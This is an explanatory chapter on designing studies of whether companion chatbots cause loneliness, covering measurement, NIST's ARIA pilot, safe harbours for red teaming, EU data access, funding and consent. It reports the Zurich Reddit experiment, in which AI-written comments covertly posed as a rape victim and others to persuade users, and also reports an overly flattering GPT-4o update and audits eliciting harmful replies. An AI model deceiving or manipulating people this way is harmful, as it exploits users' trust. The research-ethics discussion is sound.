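"Chatbots make people lonely" is too vague to test. It could mean that lonely people use chatbots more than others do, that people who start using one become lonelier, or that some designs, such as a chatbot that plays a romantic partner, do harm that others don't. A study could support one of these claims and contradict another. Before choosing a method, the evaluator has to specify the population, the exposure, the comparison, the outcome, the time span and the smallest effect that would matter.

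### From a worry to a question

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to begin by writing a theory of change with the people who have a stake in the problem. The theory sets out how one event might lead to another and what would happen otherwise. A youth worker might suggest that students who can talk to a patient chatbot at any hour stop calling their friends, and the friendships lapse. A student might object that rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot makes it easier to have with a friend. These accounts predict opposite effects on loneliness. Both involve contact with friends, so the evaluator should measure that contact as well as loneliness.

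Researchers then have to replace "people" with a specific group they can recruit. Suppose a university is considering a companion chatbot for its first-year students. The relevant population is first-year students who live away from home and don't yet use a chatbot for company. A study of adults who answer online surveys for pay would be easier to run, but its results might not apply to these students.

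The exposure can be a model, a product or a feature. A companion app combines a model with a memory, a voice, a personality and notifications, and an experiment with the whole app cannot show which of these is responsible for an effect. The evaluator must also decide whether the exposure is the offer of a chatbot or its use. Suppose a university offers students a chatbot, half of them use it, and using it makes them 4 points lonelier on a loneliness scale. The average among all students who received the offer then rises by only 2 points. The university needs this smaller figure because it controls only the offer.

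The comparison depends on what time with the chatbot would replace, which may be television or time with friends. If the control group carries on as usual, the study measures the effect of offering students a chatbot in their ordinary lives. Having the control group spend the same amount of time writing a diary comes closer to isolating the effect of getting replies.

The time span of a study can reverse its answer. One conversation may ease a student's loneliness that night, while a year of such conversations may leave the student with fewer friends. A questionnaire straight after the chat would measure only the relief. Twelve weeks, about one term, gives students time to make friends or fail to.

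Finally, the researchers decide the smallest effect that would matter, which also helps determine how many participants they need. Scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a common questionnaire, range from 20 to 80. Suppose students' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the university would withdraw the chatbot if it raised the average by 2 points. If the 95% confidence interval ran from -1 to 1.5 points, the university could conclude that any increase is probably too small to matter. An interval from -1 to 5 points would leave open whether the increase is large enough to matter, although a careless writer might describe both results as "no significant effect".

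An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If loneliness scores rise by 20 points for 5% of students and stay the same for the rest, the average rises by only 1 point, half the university's threshold. An evaluator concerned about such students should decide in advance to report the share of each group whose scores worsen by at least a set amount.

The worry is now a question that a study can answer. Among first-year students who live away from home and don't use a chatbot for company, does offering a companion chatbot raise loneliness scores by at least 2 points after twelve weeks, compared with the university's usual services?

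### Giving, altering or withdrawing the chatbot

Giving a chatbot to people who do not have one shows what happens when they start using it. This suits the university, which is deciding whether to introduce one. It is less informative about people who sought out a companion app on their own, perhaps because they were already lonely. They may use it for hours a day, whereas students who received one from a researcher may open it only twice.

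An experiment that compares versions of a chatbot answers a question about design. Every participant uses a chatbot, and researchers randomly assign the version. One four-week experiment, for example, varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about. A developer or regulator can act on such a result because it identifies something to change. But the experiment cannot show whether people would be better off without any chatbot. If both versions make people lonelier by the same amount, it will find no difference between them.

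A deactivation experiment shows what happens when existing users stop using a chatbot, which may not be the reverse of what happened when they started. Users may miss the chatbot and feel lonelier for the first week or two. If friendships lapsed during two years of heavy use, a month without the chatbot is unlikely to restore them, so loneliness could stay the same even though the chatbot had caused it. People who agree to stop may also be less attached to the chatbot than those who refuse.

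A chatbot might therefore have no effect on new users, do harm in its most flattering version, and leave long-standing users lonelier when they lose it. Experiments with seemingly conflicting results on whether chatbots cause loneliness may simply have tested different questions.

### Choosing what to measure

Self-report is the most direct measure of loneliness because loneliness is a feeling. A tested questionnaire is better than a single question about whether the chatbot made someone lonely, because participants can only answer that question by working out cause and effect. People often judge such effects poorly. In one field experiment, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed it down.

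Observed behaviour depends less on what participants believe than questionnaire answers do. Researchers can count calls to friends or evenings spent with other people, if participants consent. These measures would test the youth worker's theory, but they can't replace the questionnaire, because some people feel lonely in company and others are content alone.

A performance test suits questions about knowledge or skill. If the worry is that chatbot users lose the habit of talking to people, researchers could have each participant talk to a stranger for ten minutes and ask raters who do not know which group the participant is in to score the conversation. The raters need clear criteria, and a good score in one conversation with a stranger may not reflect how someone behaves among friends.

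Administrative records, such as visits to the counselling service or withdrawals from a course, cost little to collect once the university agrees to share them. They also cover students who stop answering questionnaires, but they are hard to interpret. A fall in counselling visits could mean that students feel better or that they are confiding in the chatbot instead of a counsellor. The evaluator should choose the main outcome before the study starts and use the others to help explain the result.

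### How expectations colour users' ratings

Many evaluations ask users to rate a model, and such ratings partly reflect what people heard about it beforehand. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant used one of six models from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Before starting, they read a page about a model from the same family, which gave its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants read about the model they were about to use, a third about a better one, and a third about a worse one.

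Participants who had read about a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a worse one, a difference of 0.66 SD. Participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of initials. After these three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present.

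The description also affected how people worked. On the task with initials, participants who expected a better model sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were closer to the model's wording. The quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5, rose with the model's true capability, but the description had no clear effect on it. Quality did not predict how much people's opinions of the model changed. Opinions improved among people who felt the model had met their expectations and among those who had become more confident working with it.

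The evidence on ratings is stronger than the evidence on quality. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about -0.2 to 0.8 SD for the difference in quality between people who expected a better model and people who expected a worse one, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. Such noisy grades make it harder to detect a link between quality and opinion.

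Morabito and colleagues extend their warning to public leaderboards, but Chatbot Arena hides the models' names from voters. Their experiment applies more directly to satisfaction surveys, where people know what they are rating. They recommend hiding a model's identity or measuring expectations and accounting for them in the analysis.

In the loneliness study, researchers can hide from participants which version of the chatbot they have, but not whether they have one. They can describe the chatbot to everyone in the same neutral words and ask beforehand what participants expect it to do for them. Advertising may affect feelings of loneliness less than it affects opinions of a product, but Morabito and colleagues did not test this.

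### From a model's behaviour to its effect on a user

In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for harms that build up over many conversations, such as a student's growing dependence on an AI companion. They criticise existing tests for usually focusing on single replies and for treating all users as the same, although people differ in expertise and state of mind and models adapt to them. They also argue that finding manipulative language in a reply doesn't show that it changed anyone's decision.

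Their first principle is to build the study around what users are trying to do. A user may intend to harm others, be harmed themselves, or harm someone else by accident, for instance by trusting a biased model when hiring. How people work with the model also matters. They may delegate a whole task, ask for suggestions, write something with it, divide the work or simply chat. Loneliness is mainly a possible harm to the user, and open-ended chat is the natural setting for studying it. An experiment in which lonely students summarise reports with a chatbot would probably miss the problem.

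Next, researchers should trace a path from a property of the model to its behaviour and then to the user. For loneliness, the path might run from training that rewards pleasing answers, through constant agreement, to less patience with friends who disagree. Researchers can use the path to decide what to vary (how often the chatbot agrees) and what to measure. The outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues list include psychological effects (such as changes in mood or belief), behaviour during and after the conversation, and the quality of anything the user and model produce together. Behaviour could include following the model's advice or disclosing personal information when it asks.

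The last principle is about how to involve people. Records of real conversations are realistic and plentiful enough to include rare events, but they are hard to obtain and provide weak evidence about causes. Controlled studies provide better evidence about causes but cost more and are more artificial. Researchers can use simulated users where exposing real people would be wrong, as with a chatbot that might encourage a teenager's emotional dependence, though simulations tend to understate differences between groups of people.

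The framework can also save money later, since developers can use a cheap test to check new models for any behaviour that experiments have shown to harm users. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that studies of individuals can miss changes in institutions and social life. If a whole year group turns to chatbots, for example, even students who never use one may find fewer people to talk to. Comparing students within that year group would not reveal this, so researchers would have to compare whole halls of residence or universities.

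### What NIST's pilot tested

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has tried to combine tests of models with tests on people in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme's three levels. Model testing uses scripted prompts to check whether an application does what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose, and researchers look for good and bad effects.

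Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around a user's diet or plan a trip. Each task stood in for a wider risk. Plot spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information because testers could safely try to extract them. The construct validity of the spoiler task depends partly on whether an application that keeps a plot secret would also protect medical records.

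Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) converted the results to scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents scores for three of the applications, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing and 2.80 in field testing, while an application for television series scored lower in model testing (2.29) than in field testing (4.29). Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the meal planner's scores may differ because users missed faults that the annotators saw, because the application handled scripted prompts badly, or because the prompts were unlike real requests. One of the eight scripted prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

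The pilot cannot show which explanation is right. The scores come without estimates of uncertainty, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. An application's overall score is the highest of its scores at the three levels, so the meal planner's overall 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted prompts, however well it did with people.

The pilot was also far from a study of second-order effects. NIST asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which measures intention, not what they later ate. Each session paired one tester with one application, without a control group planning meals from a cookbook. Schwartz and colleagues' later requirements for field testing include random assignment and repeated sessions over days or weeks, which a study of loneliness would need.

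NIST originally had larger plans for ARIA, whose leader at the time expected the full evaluation to observe thousands of people, according to Communications of the ACM's *Gauging Societal Impacts of Large Language Models*. In March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed ARIA among its programmes but described its role as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems. In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. The programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists documents only for the pilot.

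Other NIST work in 2026 has also moved away from large public field tests. A programme NIST (2026) announced in July tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. Outside researchers can borrow ARIA's questionnaires and instructions to testers, but they will have to supply the control group and the follow-up themselves.

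### Matching the question to a design

The table applies the main designs to the worry about loneliness. The ratings are rough and assume that outside researchers run the study competently.

| Question | Design | Cost | Speed | Realism | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot discourage users from seeing friends? | Scripted or simulated conversations | Low | Days | Low | Strong for the chatbot's behaviour, none for effects on people |
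| Are heavy users lonelier than other people? | Single survey | Low to medium | Weeks | Medium | Weak |
| What do users who feel lonely talk about, and how does their use change? | Records of real conversations, linked to surveys | Medium, if access is possible | Months | High | Weak |
| Does one conversation make people feel less lonely straight away? | Short online experiment | Medium | Weeks | Low to medium | Strong for the immediate effect |
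| Do new users become lonelier? | Experiment that gives people a chatbot for weeks | High | Months | Medium to high | Strong, if few people drop out |
| Does a more flattering version make users lonelier? | Experiment that alters the chatbot | High | Months | Medium to high | Strong for the difference between versions |
| Do existing users feel less lonely when they stop? | Deactivation experiment | High | Months | High | Strong for users who are willing to stop |
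| Does a university's offer of a chatbot change the use of counselling? | Field experiment with administrative records | Medium to high | A term or longer | High | Strong for the effect of the offer |
| Did loneliness rise more at universities that introduced a chatbot early? | Comparison of universities over time, without randomisation | Low to medium | Months, if records exist | High | Medium, if the universities were following similar trends |

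The cost of a study depends greatly on who runs it. A developer can randomly assign a new feature to thousands of existing users, while outsiders may have to recruit participants and build their own version of the product. A cheaper design is still useful if the evaluator changes the question to fit it. An evaluator who can afford only a survey can find out whether students who use a chatbot heavily are lonelier than other students, and which students to study next, but not whether the chatbot made them lonely.

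## Securing access, funding and consent

The university's question about companion chatbots and loneliness is now specific enough to study, but the evaluator still needs a chatbot, money and the students' consent. A developer can supply the chatbot and sometimes the money, usually with conditions.

### Who controls each part of a study

A study's independence depends on who pays for it, chooses the question, holds the data, runs the analysis and can delay publication. These are often different parties within a single study. For example, a professor with a public grant may still need usage records from a developer, who decides which ones to release.

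Outside researchers have the most control over a study when they use the same product as the public. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, opened ChatGPT accounts in the names of invented 13-year-olds. It also sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs through the API, 20 times each, and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. OpenAI had no say in the prompts, the grading or the publication date. The Center is independent of OpenAI but not neutral, because it campaigns for stricter rules. It also could not find out how often real 13-year-olds send such prompts.

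Joint projects with companies give outside researchers data they could not collect themselves. In the best-documented case, Meta worked with academics on experiments with Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. Meta paid the research costs but did not pay the academics, who preregistered the studies and had the final say over the papers. Meta's staff handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, concluded in *Independence by permission* (2023) that the research was sound but should not become the model for later work. The academics could only ask for data they knew about, and Meta's staff knew far more about what existed. MIT and OpenAI also divided the work in their joint trial of daily chatbot use.

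| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the question | Who holds the data | Who runs the analysis | Can the developer delay publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders test the public product | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders | Outsiders | Only by legal threats |
| Company grant | Developer | Researchers, within the developer's theme | Usually the researchers | Researchers | Depends on the contract |
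| Joint project | Often the developer | Both | Often the developer | Both | Often, to check for private or confidential data |
| Legal right to data | Researchers' funders | Researchers, within limits set by law | Developer or researchers | Researchers | Not directly, but it can contest the request for data |
| In-house study | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yes, or it can keep the results private |

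Researchers should state all five answers in their paper. "The funder had no role in the analysis" covers only one of them, and it can be true even when the funder is a developer that chose the research question and supplied the data.

### Obstacles to using the public product

The first obstacle is the terms of service, which commonly forbid people to collect replies automatically, get around safety features or give a false age. An auditor who opens an account as a 14-year-old may break several of these rules, even when a regulator would want to see the result. The company can then close the account or threaten to sue.

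Companies have closed the accounts of people who studied their products. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the project put people's privacy at risk, and the researchers replied that the volunteers had agreed to take part. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A ban halfway through a twelve-week study of loneliness would end the experiment for everyone whose chatbot ran on the researchers' account. To reduce this risk, researchers can ask for written permission beforehand or use a model with downloadable weights, which they can run on their own computers.

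Developers also change their products without warning. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model too flattering. Participants in a study of companionship with ChatGPT that month would have used a different version for part of the study. Randomisation would still let the researchers attribute a difference between the groups to the chatbot, but their estimate would be an average over two versions, and nobody could repeat the experiment with the withdrawn version.

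Even a small change to a model can matter for some tasks. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in its March version to 51% in its June version. Developers offer dated versions of some models through their programming interfaces, so researchers can keep using the same version until the developer retires it. Researchers who need the whole product, with its memory and notifications, can instead send it the same fifty test messages every day and look for sudden changes in the replies.

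The last obstacle is that only the developer holds the usage data. OpenAI can see how many people talk to ChatGPT late at night and how many of them return the next evening. It can also run randomised experiments (A/B tests) on its users. An outside researcher can measure loneliness in 400 volunteers better than anyone could from usage records, but cannot find out whether the volunteers resemble ordinary users.

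### The safe harbour proposal

In computer security, many companies promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them privately. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two similar protections for research on AI models. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also protect those researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by giving them an independent appeal after a suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

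*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the safe harbour as part of a wider system for reporting flaws. Researchers would submit a standard report with the name and version of the system, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the people it could affect. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of harms, not only security problems. A shared body would pass reports on to other developers, because a method that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

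People who misuse a model could claim afterwards that they were doing research. The proposal tries to prevent this by basing protection on conduct rather than job titles. Researchers have to stay within the rules, avoid unnecessary harm and report what they find. These conditions help when a case is reviewed afterwards, but an automatic filter still cannot determine why someone requested dangerous instructions. Having universities vouch for researchers would help with that, but it would exclude journalists and unaffiliated researchers. Publishing flaws could also help attackers, so the rules usually give the developer time to repair a flaw first. The rules need to set a deadline for this because a developer could abuse the delay.

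A company's promise also cannot waive other users' privacy rights or make it legal for researchers to produce illegal images. In the United States, researchers asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing technical locks so they could study generative AI. The Office refused in October 2024, partly because it thought the obstacles came mainly from other sources, such as companies' terms and account bans.

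Companies have adopted parts of the idea. After seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to academic research on model safety. Anthropic offered selected outsiders up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025 for finding ways around its models' safeguards. OpenAI ran a similar programme for biological risks in 2025, but required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published standard safe harbour terms for AI research that its clients can adopt.

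These programmes suit people who look for a dangerous reply that they can reproduce. They help the loneliness study less, because a developer could not reproduce a gradual loss of contact with friends by typing in a prompt, and a promise not to sue does not provide usage data. The safe harbour would mainly protect the scripted tests and product audits that come before a trial.

### What the Digital Services Act covers

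The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, gives researchers a legal route to data that companies hold. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in this category. ChatGPT's search function had a reported 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

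The new duties have not started yet. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, although an early news report by Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, put the deadline at the end of November. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, give researchers access to data, and undergo a yearly independent audit, although Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that companies select their own auditors.

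It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. Based on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that most conversations may fall outside the rules. For example, the rules should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

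Vermeulen and Lemoine think a broader reading is possible. The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the law requires OpenAI to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the service itself. They argue that the chat function could count as a related system. The Commission's announcement also mentions powers to examine related systems "where applicable". Snapchat is a less encouraging precedent, because the Commission designated it for its social network, not its private messages.

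This dispute matters a great deal for research on loneliness. The topic fits the law's list of systemic risks, which includes harm to minors and serious harm to mental well-being. But the conversations most likely to affect loneliness seldom involve a web search, so an applicant would have to argue that the chat function belongs to the designated service or is a related system. Nobody yet knows whether regulators will agree.

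### Who may apply and for what data

Article 40 of the DSA offers separate routes to public and non-public data. For public data, researchers apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study a systemic risk. They do not have to work for a university, so non-profit organisations can apply.

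This route has been useful for studying social networks, where many posts are public, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. It might still help outsiders who test ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes a Commission decision against the social network X, which had restricted researchers' access to public posts. Under the decision, platforms may not use their contracts to ban researchers from collecting public data automatically, or set prices that keep researchers out. The decision does not settle whether the answers ChatGPT gives to an auditor's questions count as public data.

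For non-public data, applicants must become vetted researchers. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the law in each member state. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), guidance from the Irish media regulator, lists seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
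- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them
- commit to publishing the results free of charge

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a civil society group can count as a research organisation if it carries out scientific research in the public interest. Applicants don't have to be based in the EU, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a keynote lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

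Because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, the Irish regulator decides on requests for ChatGPT data. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own country's regulator, which gives a first opinion and forwards the application. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to send OpenAI a formal request for the data or explain its refusal, though it can extend this period. If it sends a request, OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), commercial concerns should normally affect how researchers get access, and should not automatically prevent it. For instance, a company might let researchers analyse the data on a secure computer without taking a copy away.

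Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may request any type of data that meets the conditions, even if the catalogues leave it out. Bruns reports that the catalogues so far are superficial. While the rules were being prepared, researchers asked for data from platforms' A/B tests. For example, if OpenAI had randomly given some users a more agreeable version of ChatGPT, vetted researchers could find out whether those users returned more often or talked for longer, with far more people than any outside trial could recruit. The data would probably not include a measure of loneliness, so a separate experiment would still have to provide that.

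The conditions also bar researchers from sharing the data with a journal's reviewers, using it for a second project or adding a colleague to the team without a new application. Other researchers who want to check the result need their own approval. Publishing the analysis code, the exact request and a small invented dataset with the same structure would at least let reviewers run the code and look for mistakes.

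### How applications have fared

One early attempt shows how demanding the procedure is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe requesting TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened, and were refused on 19 February 2026. Their application failed five of the seven conditions. For example, they had not justified the data and period in enough detail or shown that their security was adequate.

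Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for data access through the Dutch regulator, but the decision fell under Irish law. Although both worked full-time at universities, they failed even to prove that they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* now warns that the authority assesses documents only in English or Irish. Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared the application much like one for a research grant. They now advise researchers to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

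By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for vetted data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, but some were about AI features. In mid-September, Weller told the conference that regulators had not yet approved any. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. If Weller was right, AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received the data.

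An application for ChatGPT data submitted in early January 2027 would be due for a decision in late April or early May at the earliest, and a dispute with OpenAI about the request could add to that. A research team should therefore not rely on this route alone for a study. The university could start its own trial and later use the DSA data to check how closely its students' use of the chatbot resembles that of other users.

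### Taking a developer's money

In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to 2 million dollars for outside research on AI and mental health, and in September 2026 it announced grants for research on teenagers. Researchers considering such grants should weigh how much the money would improve the study against how much control the funder would have over it.

Researchers have good reasons to accept funding from developers. A trial that follows hundreds of teenagers for months needs recruiters, clinicians and secure storage, and few universities can pay for these from their own budgets. Public funders may take most of a year to reach a decision, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Refusing a developer's money protects nobody if the study can't happen without it. It also seems fair for a company that profits from a product to pay for research into whether it does harm.

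The best evidence about the risks of industry funding comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared drug and medical device studies with different funders. Studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Part of it may exist because companies fund more promising products. But sponsors can also influence the research question and the choice of comparison, which can favour their product even when the study is well run.

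A chatbot developer could influence the evidence through what it funds, without altering any data. It might fund research on how a chatbot can support lonely teenagers, but not on whether they would be better off without one. It might also favour trials that compare the chatbot with no help over trials that compare it with a youth club. Researchers who hope for another grant may also soften their conclusions without anyone asking them to.

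Company funding can also limit a researcher's access to data. The Irish regulator requires researchers to be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing those interests is not enough. Its guidance does not rule out everyone who has received a company grant, but a researcher with current funding from OpenAI may struggle to qualify for access to OpenAI's data. Teams that want both the funding and the data should ask the regulator before signing any agreement.

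A good contract removes some of these risks. The researchers should choose the outcomes and comparison, preregister the analysis and keep the data. The company may have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to check a paper for confidential information, but should have no right to approve or stop it. Payments should not depend on the results. The protection is stronger if several companies pay into a common fund and an independent panel selects the projects, so that no company chooses who studies its product.

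Public research agendas, such as the one the AI Psychological Research Coalition published in October 2026, can help funders decide which questions deserve money. They let outsiders compare the questions researchers consider important with those that companies pay for. For example, if no company funds studies in which teenagers stop using chatbots, public funders and charities can see this and fund such studies themselves.

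### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich studied how well AI models persuade people. They did not need a company's money or data, and they did not get consent from the people they studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

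The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments responded only to the post. For personalised comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. The accounts did not disclose that a model had written the comments, although the forum's rules required it. Some comments included invented life stories, in which the model posed as a rape victim, a counsellor who worked with abuse victims or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

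In a draft paper, the researchers reported that 18% of the personalised comments, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model won a delta, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The researchers assigned the three kinds of AI comment at random, and the results suggest that personal information added little. The comparison with humans is weaker because people chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. Many human comments were presumably quick remarks, while the models wrote a full argument every time.

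The researchers defended the secrecy as necessary because people who know they are talking to a machine may argue differently, and someone trying to manipulate an election would not reveal that they were using one. They said they had read every comment before posting it to keep out harmful material, and that the risks were small compared with the value of knowing how persuasive such models are in ordinary life. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rules but considered the subject important enough to justify it.

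The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and told the members in April 2025. They objected that people had come to the forum to talk to other people, and that the researchers had manipulated members without permission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using saved posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. The researchers had falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent, and had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee.

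That committee had called the project exceptionally challenging. It had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After complaints, the university formally warned the lead researcher but at first declined to block publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minor. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university announced a stricter review process that would include consulting online communities before studies began.

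Studying people without their consent is not always wrong. US federal rules, which did not apply in Zurich, let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers should also inform participants afterwards where appropriate. A study that compares two neutral wordings of a safety notice could meet these conditions. The Reddit experiment is hard to justify under them, because a fabricated story of rape can hurt a reader who has been raped, and the researchers had other ways to study persuasion.

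The researchers could have invited members to join a separate forum and told them that some comments over the next month might come from a model. Participants would have consented without knowing which comments were artificial, and the researchers could have told them at the end. Participants might have been more suspicious than usual, which would probably have lowered the measured effect. That loss of realism seems worth accepting, especially since members who suspect that any comment may be part of an experiment will also behave less naturally in the next study.

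### Asking for consent without spoiling the experiment

Researchers often worry that full disclosure will change the result. In the loneliness study, students who read that the chatbot might make them lonely could start looking for signs of it. The consent form can leave out the hypothesis and explain that the study concerns chatbots and daily life, that each student will get a randomly chosen version, and that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Students who dislike this can decline. Afterwards, the researchers explain what they withheld and let students withdraw their data.

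Researchers must not withhold anything that could affect a reasonable person's decision to take part. Students recruited for a chatbot study need to know that the chatbot is a machine and can give bad advice, who will read their conversations, and whether the developer will receive those conversations or train on them. They also need to know what will happen if they write about suicide. If a lecturer recruits them, they need a credible assurance that refusing won't affect their marks.

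A student's consent does not cover the other people they write about. A student may paste in a friend's messages or describe a roommate's illness. The researchers can ask students to leave out names and remove identifying details before analysis, but they should not promise that the records will contain nothing about other people.

### Protecting minors and people in distress

Some first-year students are 17, so even the university's study may involve minors. Usually a parent must give permission and the young person must also agree, so either can refuse. Asking for a parent's permission can put some teenagers at risk, for instance if the study would reveal that they talk to a chatbot about their sexuality or about violence at home. Ethics boards can sometimes replace parental permission with another safeguard, such as an independent adult who advises the teenager. Researchers should always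 tell teenagers beforehand what they will keep private and what they would have to report.

Researchers should not expose minors to a danger just to measure it. Once they have used scripted and simulated tests to rule out the worst versions of a chatbot, they can run a trial comparing designs that experts consider acceptable, such as a chatbot with a daily time limit and one without. They can also ask some existing teenage users to use the chatbot less, which avoids introducing it to anyone new.

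Any large study has to prepare for participants in crisis. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate held in a study that gave 1,000 students a chatbot, one or two of them would write such messages each week. If an automatic filter caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the other students each week, a clinician would have to check about a dozen students a week, most of them flagged by mistake. The budget has to include that clinician, with cover at night and at weekends, and the plan has to state how quickly someone will respond.

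If clinicians monitor the chats and contact distressed students in the chatbot group, while nobody notices distressed students in the control group, the trial measures the effect of a chatbot plus a clinician. Researchers can reduce this difference by giving both groups the same short weekly questionnaire and the same offer of help when the answers are worrying. They still have to act on alarming messages in the chats, and they should report how often they intervened in each group.

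An independent board with the power to stop the study should review the results by group while it is running. The researchers should set the threshold for stopping in advance. For example, they could specify how many more students' loneliness scores must rise by 20 points in the chatbot group than in the comparison group. Without a fixed rule, a team that has spent two years on a trial may keep finding reasons to continue.

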